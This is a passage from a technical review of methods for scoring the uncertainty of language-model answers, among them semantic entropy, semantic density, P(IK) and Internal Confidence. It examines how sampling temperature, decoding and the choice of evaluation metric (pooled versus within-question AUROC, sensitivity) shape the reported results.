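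The negative log-probability and perplexity also swap places, although they differ only in whether the sum is divided by the number of tokens. Selecting the most probable sample may explain this. Once a system has picked an answer for its high total probability, that probability is less useful for judging whether the answer is good. The selection also favours short answers, and dividing by length can help identify those with improbable individual tokens. Vashurin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

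Some version of CoCoA, which multiplies the answer's own uncertainty by its dissimilarity to the samples, came first for every model and task in both settings, but the best version depended on which answer was scored. On translation with Llama, the perplexity version led for the most probable sample (0.617 against 0.607 for the negative log-probability version), but the order was reversed for the greedy answer (0.481 against 0.519).

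### The temperature of the reference samples

The temperature of the samples affects the score even if the scored answer stays the same. According to Kuhn and colleagues, a higher temperature makes the samples more varied, so they cover more of the meanings the model assigns probability to, but it also makes them less accurate. On both TriviaQA and CoQA, semantic entropy had its highest AUROC at an intermediate temperature of 0.5.

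The grouping also becomes unreliable at high temperatures. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers to CoQA questions were meaningless combinations of words from the supplied passage. Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 of the classifier's decisions about which answers meant the same, and 61% were right, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. Semantic entropy then did worse than length-normalised entropy, which needs no grouping.

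Too little variety among the samples also hurts performance. When Kuhn and colleagues replaced ordinary sampling with the beam search they used for the scored answer, their measure of diversity fell from 0.490 to 0.258 and semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.735.

A fixed temperature can therefore favour one method over another. Kuhn and colleagues point out that Kadavath and colleagues computed predictive entropy at temperature 1, which would have made it look like a much weaker baseline than it is at 0.5.

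Sampling at low temperature also makes predictive entropy harder to estimate. In the three-token example, the entropy is 1.03 at temperature 1 and 0.85 at temperature 0.5. If the samples are drawn at temperature 0.5 but −ln p is calculated from the probabilities at temperature 1, its average is 0.91, which matches neither entropy. Aichberger and colleagues analyse an estimator that corrects this by weighting each sample by its probability at temperature 1 divided by its probability of being drawn.

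The correction gives the right value on average but adds noise. In their worst-case bound, the number of samples needed grows with the square of the largest weight. For the three tokens, that weight is 1.9 at a temperature of 0.5, which requires about 3.6 times as many samples. At 0.1 it is about 1,900, which requires several million times as many. Real distributions may need far fewer samples than the bound implies, but the estimates also became more variable at lower temperatures in Aichberger and colleagues' simulations.

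### Tuning the temperature

Lamb and colleagues tested whether a temperature fitted to data works better than a fixed 0.5 or 1. They fitted a single temperature using questions with known answers. One version minimises the average −ln p of the correct tokens. Another does this only where the model's most likely token is correct, and pushes the distribution towards uniform where it is wrong. They then drew ten answers per test question and grouped them by meaning as usual.

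They tried scoring two kinds of answer. The first was the greedy answer. For the second, they chose up to four answers from the group with the highest confidence and counted the response as right if at least one of them was right. The table shows the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Dataset | Scored answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Tuned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
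| TriviaQA | Greedy | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| TriviaQA | Top group | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | Greedy | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| Natural Questions | Top group | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | Greedy | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |
| SQuAD | Top group | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

The greedy rows are the cleaner test of temperature because the greedy answer does not depend on it, so the labels stay the same across each row and only the score changes. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.078, which is larger than many of the gaps between rival methods. This agrees with Kuhn and colleagues' preference for 0.5 and with the example of questions A and B, where samples drawn at a lower temperature suited an answer chosen at a low temperature.

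Tuning added a smaller gain on the first two datasets and a larger one on SQuAD, where the model reads a passage before answering. Lamb and colleagues also tested three other ways of turning the groups into probabilities. In the 24 comparisons for Qwen, the tuned temperature beat a temperature of 1 every time and beat 0.5 in 21. The three exceptions were on Natural Questions.

Lamb and colleagues also conclude that taking the answer from the top group is better than generating it in a separate greedy run, because the answer and the score then come from the same distribution. This reasoning fits the theory, but the comparison is uneven. A response from the top group gets up to four chances to be right and a greedy answer gets only one, so the two settings differ in their labelling rules as well as their answers. The differences between the settings were also small compared with the effect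 of temperature, except on SQuAD with a tuned temperature.

Two methods more flexible than the single temperature did less well overall. One predicts a separate temperature for each token, and the other rescales and shifts the logit of every word in the vocabulary. Lamb and colleagues suggest that these methods use much of their flexibility on filler words, which are frequent but carry little meaning, whereas a single temperature has to suit the whole answer.

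The best temperature probably depends on the task and model. Lin, Feng and colleagues varied the temperature for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. The model reasoned step by step. The methods generally performed better as the temperature rose towards 1. Above 1, two of the methods for long texts got worse, while a version of semantic entropy that ignores unimportant words kept improving.

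### Decoding the answer in other ways

G-NLL, the negative log-probability of the greedy answer, needs no reference samples, but it still depends on how the model produces its one sequence. Aichberger and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA. They always scored the greedy answer, but took the negative log-probability from a greedy sequence, a beam-search sequence or a sequence sampled at one of several temperatures.

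Greedy sequences gave a clearly higher AUROC than sampled ones, and beam search added a little more. Aichberger and colleagues take this as support for their theory, since the methods that came closer to the most probable sequence did better. But a sampled sequence is also at a disadvantage because it may be a different answer from the one that gets the label. In the Australian example, the sample might be "Sydney", with a score of 1.82, while the label is for "Canberra", whose score is 1.13. The experiment does not separate these two effects. Beam search can also return a different answer from the greedy one, so its small advantage suggests that coming closer to the most probable sequence does help.

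Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, generated answers with nine decoding methods, so both the answer and its score changed with the method. They computed the negative log-probability and the average token entropy for each answer, and measured how well these predicted its quality. The tasks were trivia questions, summarization, translation and programming.

Contrastive search had the best results on average, followed by greedy decoding. Contrastive search chooses among the most probable tokens but penalises those that resemble earlier text, which reduces repetition. With the negative log-probability as the score, its average PRR (multiplied by 100) was 24.0 against 23.6 for greedy decoding on Llama3-8B-RLHF, and 31.4 against 30.5 on Zephyr-7B. For Llama2-7B-Chat, the printed averages do not match the individual results beside them, which average 24.5 for contrastive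 search and 24.6 for greedy decoding.

These leads are too small to justify changing the decoding method. Hashimoto and colleagues also chose the best settings of each method for each dataset, and greedy decoding has no settings. This gives contrastive search a slight advantage that a user without labelled data would not have.

Some of the other methods did much worse. Beam search averaged 14.0 on Llama3-8B-RLHF, about ten points below greedy decoding. It did better in more cases on an earlier version of the model that had been trained on example answers but not yet on human preferences.

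The results are poor partly because several methods alter the probabilities during generation, so the score is no longer the answer's negative log-probability under the model. On TriviaQA with Llama2-7B-Chat, the average score was 8 for greedy decoding but 1,752 for diverse beam search. For SLED, which adjusts the logits using information from earlier layers of the model, it was −1,721. A true negative log-probability cannot be negative, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Computing the score from the model's unaltered probabilities would have shown how much of the difference came from the answers themselves.

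In a smaller experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues sampled answers from Llama2-7B-Chat at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.2. With the negative log-probability as the score, the average PRR was 30.8, compared with 31.2 for greedy decoding. Sampling did little harm here, probably because the score and the label were for the same answer. It made a clear difference in Aichberger and colleagues' test, where the score came from a sampled sequence but the label was for the greedy answer.

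### If the samples do not contain the scored answer

A greedy answer produced separately may not appear among the samples. If the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the chance that five samples all miss it is 3%, but at a probability of 0.2 the chance is 33%. To measure how this affects uncertainty scores, Lin, Feng and colleagues drew five samples per question and used an entailment classifier to check whether at least one supported the greedy answer. They then computed the AUROC separately for questions with and without a supporting sample.

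The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA and a similar set of questions, 2WikimultihopQA. LUQ-Pair is a sampling-based score designed for long answers.

| Dataset | Score | Greedy answer among the samples | Greedy answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikimultihopQA | Length-normalised entropy | 0.7225 | 0.3957 |
| 2WikimultihopQA | LUQ-Pair | 0.7152 | 0.4201 |
| HotpotQA | Length-normalised entropy | 0.8176 | 0.4260 |
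| HotpotQA | LUQ-Pair | 0.8572 | 0.5347 |

Three of the four figures in the last column are below 0.5, which means that right answers tended to have higher uncertainty than wrong ones. This can happen because semantic entropy doesn't take the scored answer into account. If the greedy answer is "Canberra" and all five samples are "Sydney", the samples have a semantic entropy of 0, but their agreement is evidence against the scored answer. If the five samples name five different cities, the entropy is high, but the evidence against "Canberra" is weaker.

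The questions with missing answers are probably also harder, since a greedy answer is more likely to be missing if the model rarely gives it. This may explain some of the drop. But difficulty alone can't easily explain values well below 0.5, because a score that became uninformative would fall only to about 0.5.

Lin, Feng and colleagues' first remedy is to add the greedy answer to the samples before computing the entropy. Adding "Canberra" to five samples of "Sydney" raises the entropy from 0 to 0.45. The entropy would have stayed at 0 if the greedy answer had also been "Sydney", so the score now depends on whether the greedy answer conflicts with the samples. The increase shrinks as the number of "Sydney" samples grows, as it did for claims in a long text, whereas the share of samples that agree with the scored answer stays at 0.

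Their second remedy is a new score, LCA-UQ (label-confidence-aware uncertainty quantification), which compares the confidence in the scored answer with the spread of the whole set. Let P be the confidence in the greedy answer g, and let Q be exp(−E), where E is the semantic entropy of the samples with g included. The score is

U = P ln(P / Q) = P (ln P + E).

The formula is one term of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Lin, Feng and colleagues present U as a measure of uncertainty, but as printed it rises with P whenever P is more than about 0.37 times Q, so greater confidence in the answer usually gives a higher uncertainty score.

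In the Australian example, using the shares of the ten samples as P and their semantic entropy of 0.90 as E gives scores of 0.23 for "Canberra", −0.09 for "Sydney" and −0.14 for "Melbourne", so the best-supported answer looks the most uncertain. Reversing the sign would put the three cities in the right order, but an answer given ten times out of ten, which scores 0 because P = 1 and E = 0, would then look more uncertain than "Canberra" with six out of ten. The confidences in the experiments come from token probabilities and may not behave like these shares, but the formula has no clear direction in general.

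The reported gains are nevertheless large. Averaged over four models and four datasets, adding LCA-UQ to length-normalised entropy raised the AUROC from 0.734 to 0.811, and adding it to LUQ, a related score for long texts, raised it from 0.798 to 0.849. It is less clear which answer these figures are for. Lin, Feng and colleagues describe the method with a greedy answer, but write in an appendix that their main experiments used the most probable answer from the largest group of samples.

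They also tried using the plain average of P and Q instead of the formula. This average rises with confidence in the answer and falls with entropy. For Llama, it beat the original score in all six comparisons and roughly matched or beat LCA-UQ in two of them. On 2WikimultihopQA, for example, it raised the AUROC of one version of semantic entropy from 0.748 to 0.871, compared with 0.872 for LCA-UQ. Much of the improvement may therefore come simply from including the model's confidence in the answer that gets the label.

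## Scoring every answer instead of one

The result of a test can depend on which answer it scores, so one remedy is to score every answer the model has produced. Lin and colleagues did this in *Generating with Confidence*. They drew 20 answers to each question, had gpt-3.5-turbo judge all of them, and used the same 20 as the reference samples.

### A separate target for each kind of score

Lin and colleagues had 20 judged answers per question, so they could test each type of score against its own target. They tested question-level scores, U(x), against expected accuracy, which here is the share of the 20 answers that are right. They tested answer-specific scores, C(x, y), against whether the answer y is right. For this second test, they ranked the first answers to all the questions by confidence, did the same with the second answers, and so on, then averaged the 20 results.

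The main comparison uses AUARC because expected accuracy is not a yes-or-no label. AUARC is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a system refuses more and more of them, here on a scale from 0 to 100. A question-level score gets the same AUARC in both tests because the system refuses the same questions whichever of the 20 answers the test labels, and the average of the 20 labels is the expected accuracy. For LLaMA on Natural Questions, for example, semantic entropy had an AUARC of 36.03 in both tests. An answer-specific score can do better in the second test because it lets the system refuse one answer to a question and accept another.

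How much scoring each answer can improve on scoring each question depends on the model and the dataset. For LLaMA on Natural Questions, an oracle that refuses the questions with the lowest expected accuracy first reaches 47.67, and an oracle that refuses wrong answers first reaches 57.69. No question-level score can exceed the first figure, so information about the particular answer can add at most 10.02 points to the best question-level score. For LLaMA2 on TriviaQA, the two oracles reach 96.50 and 96.92, a difference of only 0.42 points.

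The second oracle's score depends only on the model's overall accuracy, a. This oracle refuses all the wrong answers before any right ones. If it keeps a share k of the answers, their accuracy is a/k when k is larger than a, and 1 otherwise. The area under the curve of accuracy against k is a(1 − ln a), which gives 57.7 for LLaMA's accuracy of 23.63% and 96.9 for LLaMA2's accuracy of 76.24%.

The first oracle's result also depends on how the right answers are spread across the questions. If a model got each question either always right or always wrong, the two oracles would do equally well. If every question had the same expected accuracy, the first oracle would do no better than refusing at random.

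The degree score, which measures how similar an answer is to the samples, has a question-level version and an answer-specific one. The table compares the gain from switching to the answer-specific version with the room for improvement.

| Dataset | Model | Oracle, by question | Oracle, by answer | Room | Degree, U(x) | Degree, C(x, y) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | LLaMA | 47.67 | 57.69 | 10.02 | 41.07 | 46.54 | 5.47 |
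| Natural Questions | OPT | 23.28 | 29.65 | 6.37 | 18.43 | 21.30 | 2.87 |
| Natural Questions | LLaMA2 | 77.62 | 80.22 | 2.60 | 63.41 | 63.55 | 0.14 |
| Natural Questions | gpt-3.5-turbo | 90.65 | 91.97 | 1.32 | 74.35 | 74.67 | 0.32 |
| CoQA | OPT | 79.41 | 87.15 | 7.74 | 73.91 | 77.83 | 3.92 |
| CoQA | LLaMA | 86.29 | 91.85 | 5.56 | 81.50 | 84.60 | 3.10 |
| CoQA | LLaMA2 | 96.92 | 97.55 | 0.63 | 90.18 | 89.75 | −0.43 |
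| CoQA | gpt-3.5-turbo | 97.45 | 97.80 | 0.35 | 88.63 | 88.02 | −0.61 |
| TriviaQA | OPT | 54.72 | 60.68 | 5.96 | 52.06 | 56.11 | 4.05 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA | 87.03 | 91.24 | 4.21 | 85.27 | 88.86 | 3.59 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA2 | 96.50 | 96.92 | 0.42 | 93.05 | 93.19 | 0.14 |
| TriviaQA | gpt-3.5-turbo | 99.09 | 99.17 | 0.08 | 95.00 | 94.94 | −0.06 |

The degree score gained between 2.9 and 5.5 points with LLaMA and OPT, where there was room to improve by at least 4.2 points. With LLaMA2 and gpt-3.5-turbo, where there was room for at most 2.6, it gained nothing or lost slightly. The losses probably come from phrasing. When nearly all the answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the differences between their degrees have little to do with correctness and mostly add noise.

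Temperature explains only part of the contrast between the models. Lin and colleagues sampled LLaMA2 at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least probable tokens, but sampled the other models at 1 without this cut-off. When they lowered LLaMA's temperature to 0.5, its room shrank from 10.0 points to about 3.6 on Natural Questions, and from 4.2 to about 0.5 on TriviaQA. But gpt-3.5-turbo had little room even at a temperature of 1, perhaps because its training as a chat assistant made its answers less varied.

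Lin and colleagues also used the question-level score U(x) to predict whether individual answers were right, so its AUROC can be compared with that of the answer-specific score. For LLaMA, switching from the question-level to the answer-specific degree score raised the AUROC from 0.759 to 0.840 on Natural Questions and from 0.871 to 0.946 on TriviaQA. For gpt-3.5-turbo on CoQA, the same switch lowered the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.694.

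More samples helped only the answer-specific version. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.888 with 3 samples, 0.920 with 5, 0.939 with 10 and 0.946 with 20. The question-level version stayed between 0.871 and 0.880. Apparently, a few samples are enough to tell a hard question from an easy one, but judging a particular answer takes more.

A score can be specific to each answer and still perform poorly. P(True), which scores each answer separately, had an AUROC of only 0.592 for LLaMA on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy reached 0.766 on the same answers, although it gave all 20 answers to a question the same value.

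### Scattered and repeated mistakes

The gap between the two oracles is the most that answer-specific information could add. Whether a real score can use that information depends on how the model's mistakes are distributed.

Suppose a model answers the easy half of the questions correctly in 80% of its samples and the hard half correctly in 20%. For each easy question, the remaining 20% of samples all give the same wrong answer. The test samples many answers to each of many questions and ranks all the answers together, which is called a pooled evaluation.

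A perfect question-level score ranks every answer to an easy question above every answer to a hard one. Since 80% of the right answers are to easy questions and 80% of the wrong answers are to hard ones, a random right answer outranks a random wrong one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two answers tie with probability 0.32, when both are to easy questions or both are to hard ones. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80, the highest any question-level score can reach.

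Now score each answer by its frequency, the share of samples that agree with it. If the wrong answers to a hard question are scattered, with eight of them at 10% each, the frequencies are:

- 0.8 for right answers to easy questions
- 0.2 for wrong answers to easy questions
- 0.2 for right answers to hard questions
- 0.1 for wrong answers to hard questions

Frequency ranks every right–wrong pair correctly except those in which both answers have a frequency of 0.2. These make up 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the pairs, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.98.

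If the model instead repeats one wrong answer to each hard question in 80% of its samples, that answer gets a frequency score of 0.8, the same as a right answer to an easy question, and the AUROC falls to 0.50. Entropy fails as well, because the answers to easy and hard questions now both split 80–20.

| Wrong answers to a hard question | Perfect question-level score | Entropy | Frequency of the answer |
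|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, at 10% each | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Two, at 40% each | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| One, at 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The perfect question-level score stays at 0.80 throughout because it uses the expected accuracy, which cannot be determined from unlabeled samples. A well-trained P(IK), which predicts expected accuracy from the question, could perform almost as well. When a model repeats its mistakes, such a score would beat answer frequency by a wide margin, even though it ignores the answer.

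### Ten beam-search answers per question

Qiu and Miikkulainen used a pooled evaluation to test semantic density, their answer-specific score. The evaluation covered seven Llama, Mistral and Mixtral models and four question-answering datasets, with 990 to 1,800 questions from each dataset. For every question, they generated ten answers with diverse beam search. They scored each unique answer among the ten and counted it as right if its ROUGE-L overlap with a dataset answer was above 0.3. The ten also served as the reference answers for every method that needs them.

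Semantic density had the best AUROC in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, including one tie. The degree score beat it in the other two, Llama-3-8B on CoQA (0.795 against 0.738) and Llama-2-70B on Natural Questions (0.691 against 0.676). Qiu and Miikkulainen explain that the models' sequence probabilities, which the degree score does not use, were badly calibrated in these two cases.

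The table gives the AUROC for Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA and the average over all 28 combinations.

| Score | Kind | Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | C(x, y) | 0.848 | 0.774 |
| Degree | C(x, y) | 0.824 | 0.738 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | C(x, y) | 0.675 | 0.695 |
| Semantic entropy | U(x) | 0.672 | 0.622 |
| Predictive entropy | U(x) | 0.556 | 0.612 |
| Length-normalised entropy | U(x) | 0.574 | 0.600 |
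| P(True) | C(x, y) | 0.589 | 0.586 |

On average, three of the four answer-specific scores beat every question-level score, but the fourth, P(True), came last. For Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, semantic density beat semantic entropy by 0.176 but the older, simpler degree score by only 0.024. Most of the advantage over semantic entropy therefore comes from something the two leading scores share. Both are answer-specific, and both use graded similarities instead of sorting answers into groups, so the experiment does not separate the effects of these two features.

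Qiu and Miikkulainen also tried the later version of semantic entropy from Farquhar and colleagues, which reached 0.726 in the same case and narrowed semantic density's lead to 0.122. On CoQA, however, the later version did worse than the original with all seven models.

### Does counting unique answers favour one kind of score?

Scoring each unique answer once gives frequent and rare answers equal weight. The test therefore loses much of the difference that a question-level score is meant to detect, between questions the model usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong.

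In the example with scattered mistakes, an easy question has two distinct answers, one right and one wrong, and a hard question has nine, of which one is right. Counting each distinct answer once lowers the highest AUROC that a question-level score can reach from 0.80 to 0.69, but lowers the AUROC of answer frequency only from 0.98 to 0.97. If every question had exactly one distinct right answer and one distinct wrong answer, any question-level score would get 0.50 under this counting, however well it predicted the model's accuracy.

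The effect is probably smaller in the real experiment, because different wordings of the same answer count as separate answers. A well-known fact can still appear several times among the ten, and an easy question then has more right answers than a hard one.

Two other features of the set-up favour semantic density. The answers came from diverse beam search, which suits semantic density because its formula uses each distinct answer only once. Entropy estimates assume that answers are drawn at random from the model, and Kuhn and colleagues had found that semantic entropy did worse when beam search supplied them. Qiu and Miikkulainen also rescaled the token probabilities with a temperature of 0.1, a step they list only for semantic density.

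A second experiment provides a partial check. Diverse beam search produced the ten answers, one from each of ten groups. The first group searches greedily for the most probable answer, and later groups have to differ more from the earlier ones. Qiu and Miikkulainen computed the AUROC separately for each group's answers and averaged it over the four datasets. Each AUROC uses one answer per question, so an easy question with few distinct answers counts as much as a hard question with many.

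Semantic density did well in every group, from the greediest to the most diverse. The other methods did consistently worse or varied from group to group. Semantic density's lead therefore extends to the kind of answer most systems return, and does not come only from counting unique answers. The check is partial because the reference answers still came from beam search, which puts the entropy scores at a disadvantage in every group.

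Semantic density also kept its lead when answers were graded more strictly. As Qiu and Miikkulainen raised the ROUGE-L threshold from 0.1 to 1, its AUROC generally rose, while that of most other methods fell. In a smaller test on one-sentence summaries of documents, semantic density ranked first with six of the seven models, but its AUROC was only between 0.55 and 0.68.

### Ranking answers to the same question

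Pooled AUROC hardly measures whether a score can tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question, even on a test with ten answers per question. Suppose each of N questions has k scored answers, r of them right. There are then Nr right answers and N(k − r) wrong ones, which makes N²r(k − r) pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Only r(k − r) of these pairs come from each question, or Nr(k − r) from all N questions, so one pair in N compares two answers to the same question. The share is even smaller if some questions have more right answers than others.

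Qiu and Miikkulainen used 1,705 questions from TriviaQA, so roughly 0.06% of their pairs were two answers to the same question. Ranking all of these pairs correctly instead of incorrectly would change the pooled AUROC by only about 0.0006. The tests by Lin and colleagues contain no such pairs, because each of their 20 rankings has one answer per question.

Pooled AUROC rewards answer-specific information, but through pairs of answers to different questions. In the example with scattered mistakes, the perfect question-level score gives the same value to all answers to equally difficult questions. Frequency beats that score mainly because it separates right answers to one question from wrong answers to another of the same difficulty.

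A score can also do well on such pairs and still rank the answers to many questions in the wrong order. In the middle row of the earlier table, each hard question has two wrong answers at 40% and a right answer at 20%, so frequency ranks both wrong answers above the right one. Yet its pooled AUROC is 0.82, slightly higher than that of the perfect question-level score.

Within-question AUROC measures this ability directly. For a question with r right and w wrong sampled answers, it is

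AUROC(x) = (number of pairs in which the right answer scores higher + ½ × number of ties) / (r × w).

The final figure is the average over all questions that have at least one right and one wrong answer. Any U(x) gets exactly 0.5, even if it predicts the expected accuracy of every question exactly, because it gives all answers to a question the same value and every pair is a tie.

In the Australian example, six of the ten samples are right and each has a frequency of 0.6. Three wrong samples have a frequency of 0.3, and one has 0.1. The right answer has the higher frequency in all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong sample, so the within-question AUROC is 1. If Sydney were the capital, three samples would be right and seven wrong. The right answer would have the higher frequency in only three of the 21 pairs, those with Melbourne, and the AUROC would be 0.14.

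For the invented mixture of easy and hard questions, the within-question AUROC of frequency is 1 when the mistakes are scattered. It is 0.5 in the other two cases, because frequency ranks the answers perfectly for the easy questions and in reverse for the hard ones. The pooled AUROCs for those two cases were 0.82 and 0.50, so pooled AUROC can differ a lot between scores that are equally good at comparing answers to the same question.

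Within-question AUROC matters for a system that generates several answers and has to choose one. A question-level score cannot help with this choice, because it is the same for every answer to a question. Lin and colleagues picked the sampled answer with the highest confidence score for each question, without refusing any questions. They report that most of their confidence scores improved accuracy significantly.

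The measure also has two weaknesses. First, it leaves out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. For a model such as LLaMA2 on TriviaQA, whose answers to a given question are usually all right or all wrong, the result may depend on a small and unusual set of questions. Second, it does not test whether scores are comparable between questions. Subtracting a different constant from the scores for each question would leave the within-question AUROC unchanged, but could make the score useless for deciding which questions to refuse. A system that both chooses an answer and decides whether to return it needs a score that does well on both the pooled and the within-question measure.

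### Stability and sensitivity

A score can have a good AUROC without using the answer at all. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. (This is a different group from the Xia and colleagues who wrote the survey discussed earlier.) Each question had a random difficulty d between 0 and 1, and each answer to it was right with probability 1 − d. A score that returned 1 − d for every answer was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.83. Its within-question AUROC would be 0.5.

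Xia and colleagues propose three further tests of a confidence score. Robustness means that the score stays the same when the prompt's instructions change in wording but not in meaning. For a fixed question and prompt, stability means that answers with the same meaning get the same score, and sensitivity means that answers with different meanings get different scores.

To measure stability and sensitivity, Xia and colleagues sample ten answers at a temperature of 0.7 and have GPT-4o group them by meaning. Stability is one minus the standard deviation of the scores in the largest group, averaged over the questions. For sensitivity, let D(A, B) be the average absolute difference between the score of an answer from group A and that of an answer from group B. The sensitivity for one question is

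| D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest) |,

and the reported figure is again the average over the questions. It is high when a change of meaning moves the score much more than a change of wording does.

In the Australian example, the largest group is Canberra and the smallest is Melbourne. The share of agreeing samples is 0.6 for every Canberra answer and 0.1 for Melbourne, so this score has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5. Semantic entropy also has a stability of 1, but its sensitivity is 0. Xia and colleagues did not test scores based on agreement between samples in their experiments, because their own measures also depend on several samples. They add that such scores are not necessarily sensitive, since two different answers that occur equally often would get the same value.

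Their experiments covered 10 methods, 11 models and 4 sets of factual questions. The table shows results averaged over the models for six of the methods on two of the datasets, SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (questions about entities, many of them obscure). SAPLMA is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the model's activations at the end of the answer. In these experiments, P(IK) was a similar classifier that used the activations at the end of the question. Platt scaling adjusts the sequence likelihood to improve its calibration.

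| Score | AUROC, SciQ | Sensitivity, SciQ | AUROC, PopQA | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK) | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Sequence likelihood, Platt scaling | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

P(IK) had a sensitivity of 0, as expected of a question-level score. But on PopQA it had a higher AUROC than P(True) and a far higher one than verbal confidence, although both of those scores can depend on the answer. Anyone relying on the usual test would therefore pick P(IK) over P(True), even for a system that has to choose between several answers. Verbal confidence could in principle vary with the answer, but the models stated almost the same number whatever the answer was.

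All ten methods had a stability of at least 0.92 on these two datasets, so low sensitivity was the more common fault. Xia and colleagues suggest that methods are more sensitive when they use information from near the end of the answer. The difference between SAPLMA and P(IK) fits this explanation. Across models and methods, sensitivity had a weak rank correlation with AUROC (0.26, where 1 means identical rankings). By comparison, two standard calibration measures had a correlation of 0.64 with each other.

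Sensitivity needs no correctness labels, so it is easy to compute and useful for questions with disputed answers. But it measures only how much a score changes, not whether it changes in the right direction. A score that always rated wrong answers above right ones could be very sensitive. In the simulation, a score that returned 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities that depended only on the question's difficulty, had a sensitivity of 0.18, as high as P(True)'s on SciQ. The random score could still be identified by its stability of 0.72.

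Sensitivity also depends on the scale of the score. Platt scaling compresses or stretches the sequence likelihood but normally keeps the order of its values, so the AUROC did not change, but on PopQA the sensitivity fell from 0.20 to 0.04. A low sensitivity can therefore mean that a score does not depend on the answer, or only that its values are close together. Within-question AUROC avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, but it needs labels.

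### Variation between and within answers

Some scores change even when the question and answer stay the same. For example, a model that reasons about an answer before stating its confidence may give a different number on a second attempt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which trains models to state a calibrated confidence with each answer, measures this variation by sampling several assessments of the same answer.

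For a single question, this variation is one of two parts of the total variance:

Var(C) = average variance for a fixed answer + variance between the answers' mean scores.

Variance in a model's confidence in a fixed answer is noise, and only the variance between answers can help to choose among them. Suppose a model assesses "Canberra" twice, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and "Sydney" twice, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.4. The variance for each answer is 0.01. The mean scores are 0.8 and 0.5, and the variance between them is 0.0225. About 70% of the total variance of 0.0325 therefore reflects which answer the model was assessing.

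Low variance for a fixed answer is not enough to make a score useful for this choice. P(IK) returns the same number every time, whatever the answer, so it has no variance either for a fixed answer or between answers. If the model had stated 0.9 and 0.7 for "Sydney" and 0.6 and 0.4 for "Canberra", both variances would have been the same as before, but the score would have favoured the wrong city.

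## When the question is the right thing to score

Some decisions come before the model has written anything. A system may have to choose whether to answer a question itself, look up documents first, or pass the question to a stronger model. At that point there is no answer y to score, so any score has to be a U(x).

### Scoring a question before answering it

P(IK) is a score of this kind, but it requires training on marked answers. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* introduces a method called Internal Confidence that normally needs no training. The prompt contains the question and an instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether the model can answer it accurately. The basic score is the probability of "Yes" at the end of the prompt, divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so the model doesn't have to write a reply.

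A language model processes text in layers, and normally converts only the last layer's output for the last token into probabilities for the next token. Internal Confidence applies the same conversion at every layer and for several tokens near the end of the prompt, which gives a grid of "Yes" probabilities. The final score is a weighted average of the grid, with weights that fall off as exp(−d²), where d is the distance in layers or tokens from the end. The last token at the last layer therefore has about half of the total weight, and its immediate neighbours have nearly all the rest.

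The researchers label each question by whether the model's greedy answer is correct, because this label takes little compute and is repeatable. For a fixed model, the question determines the greedy answer, so the label avoids the usual mismatch between a question-level score and the label of a single answer. It therefore suits a system that returns greedy answers, while expected accuracy would suit one that samples its replies.

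The table compares Internal Confidence with two scores that require generated answers. The AUROCs and the times are for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Score | What the model must generate | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K | Seconds per question, TriviaQA | Seconds per question, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | Nothing | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the answer | One answer | 0.769 | 0.703 | 0.685 | 2.5 | 25.1 |
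| Semantic entropy | Several answers | 0.723 | 0.663 | 0.600 | 139.5 | 151.8 |

The researchers describe Internal Confidence as the best method on GSM8K, but in their results the probability of the answer did better on all three datasets. They concede elsewhere that the method lags behind scores computed from answers. Among scores that use only the question, Internal Confidence had the highest average AUROC for Qwen (0.671) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.642). For the smaller Phi-3 model, it tied with the basic "Yes" probability at 0.598.

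The case for Internal Confidence is therefore its speed, but that advantage is smaller than the times in the table suggest. If the system lets the model answer, the model has to generate the answer anyway, and getting the answer's probability takes almost no extra time. Scoring the question first saves time only on the questions that the model then doesn't answer. If a system passes on 30% of its questions, it avoids generating 30% of the small model's answers.

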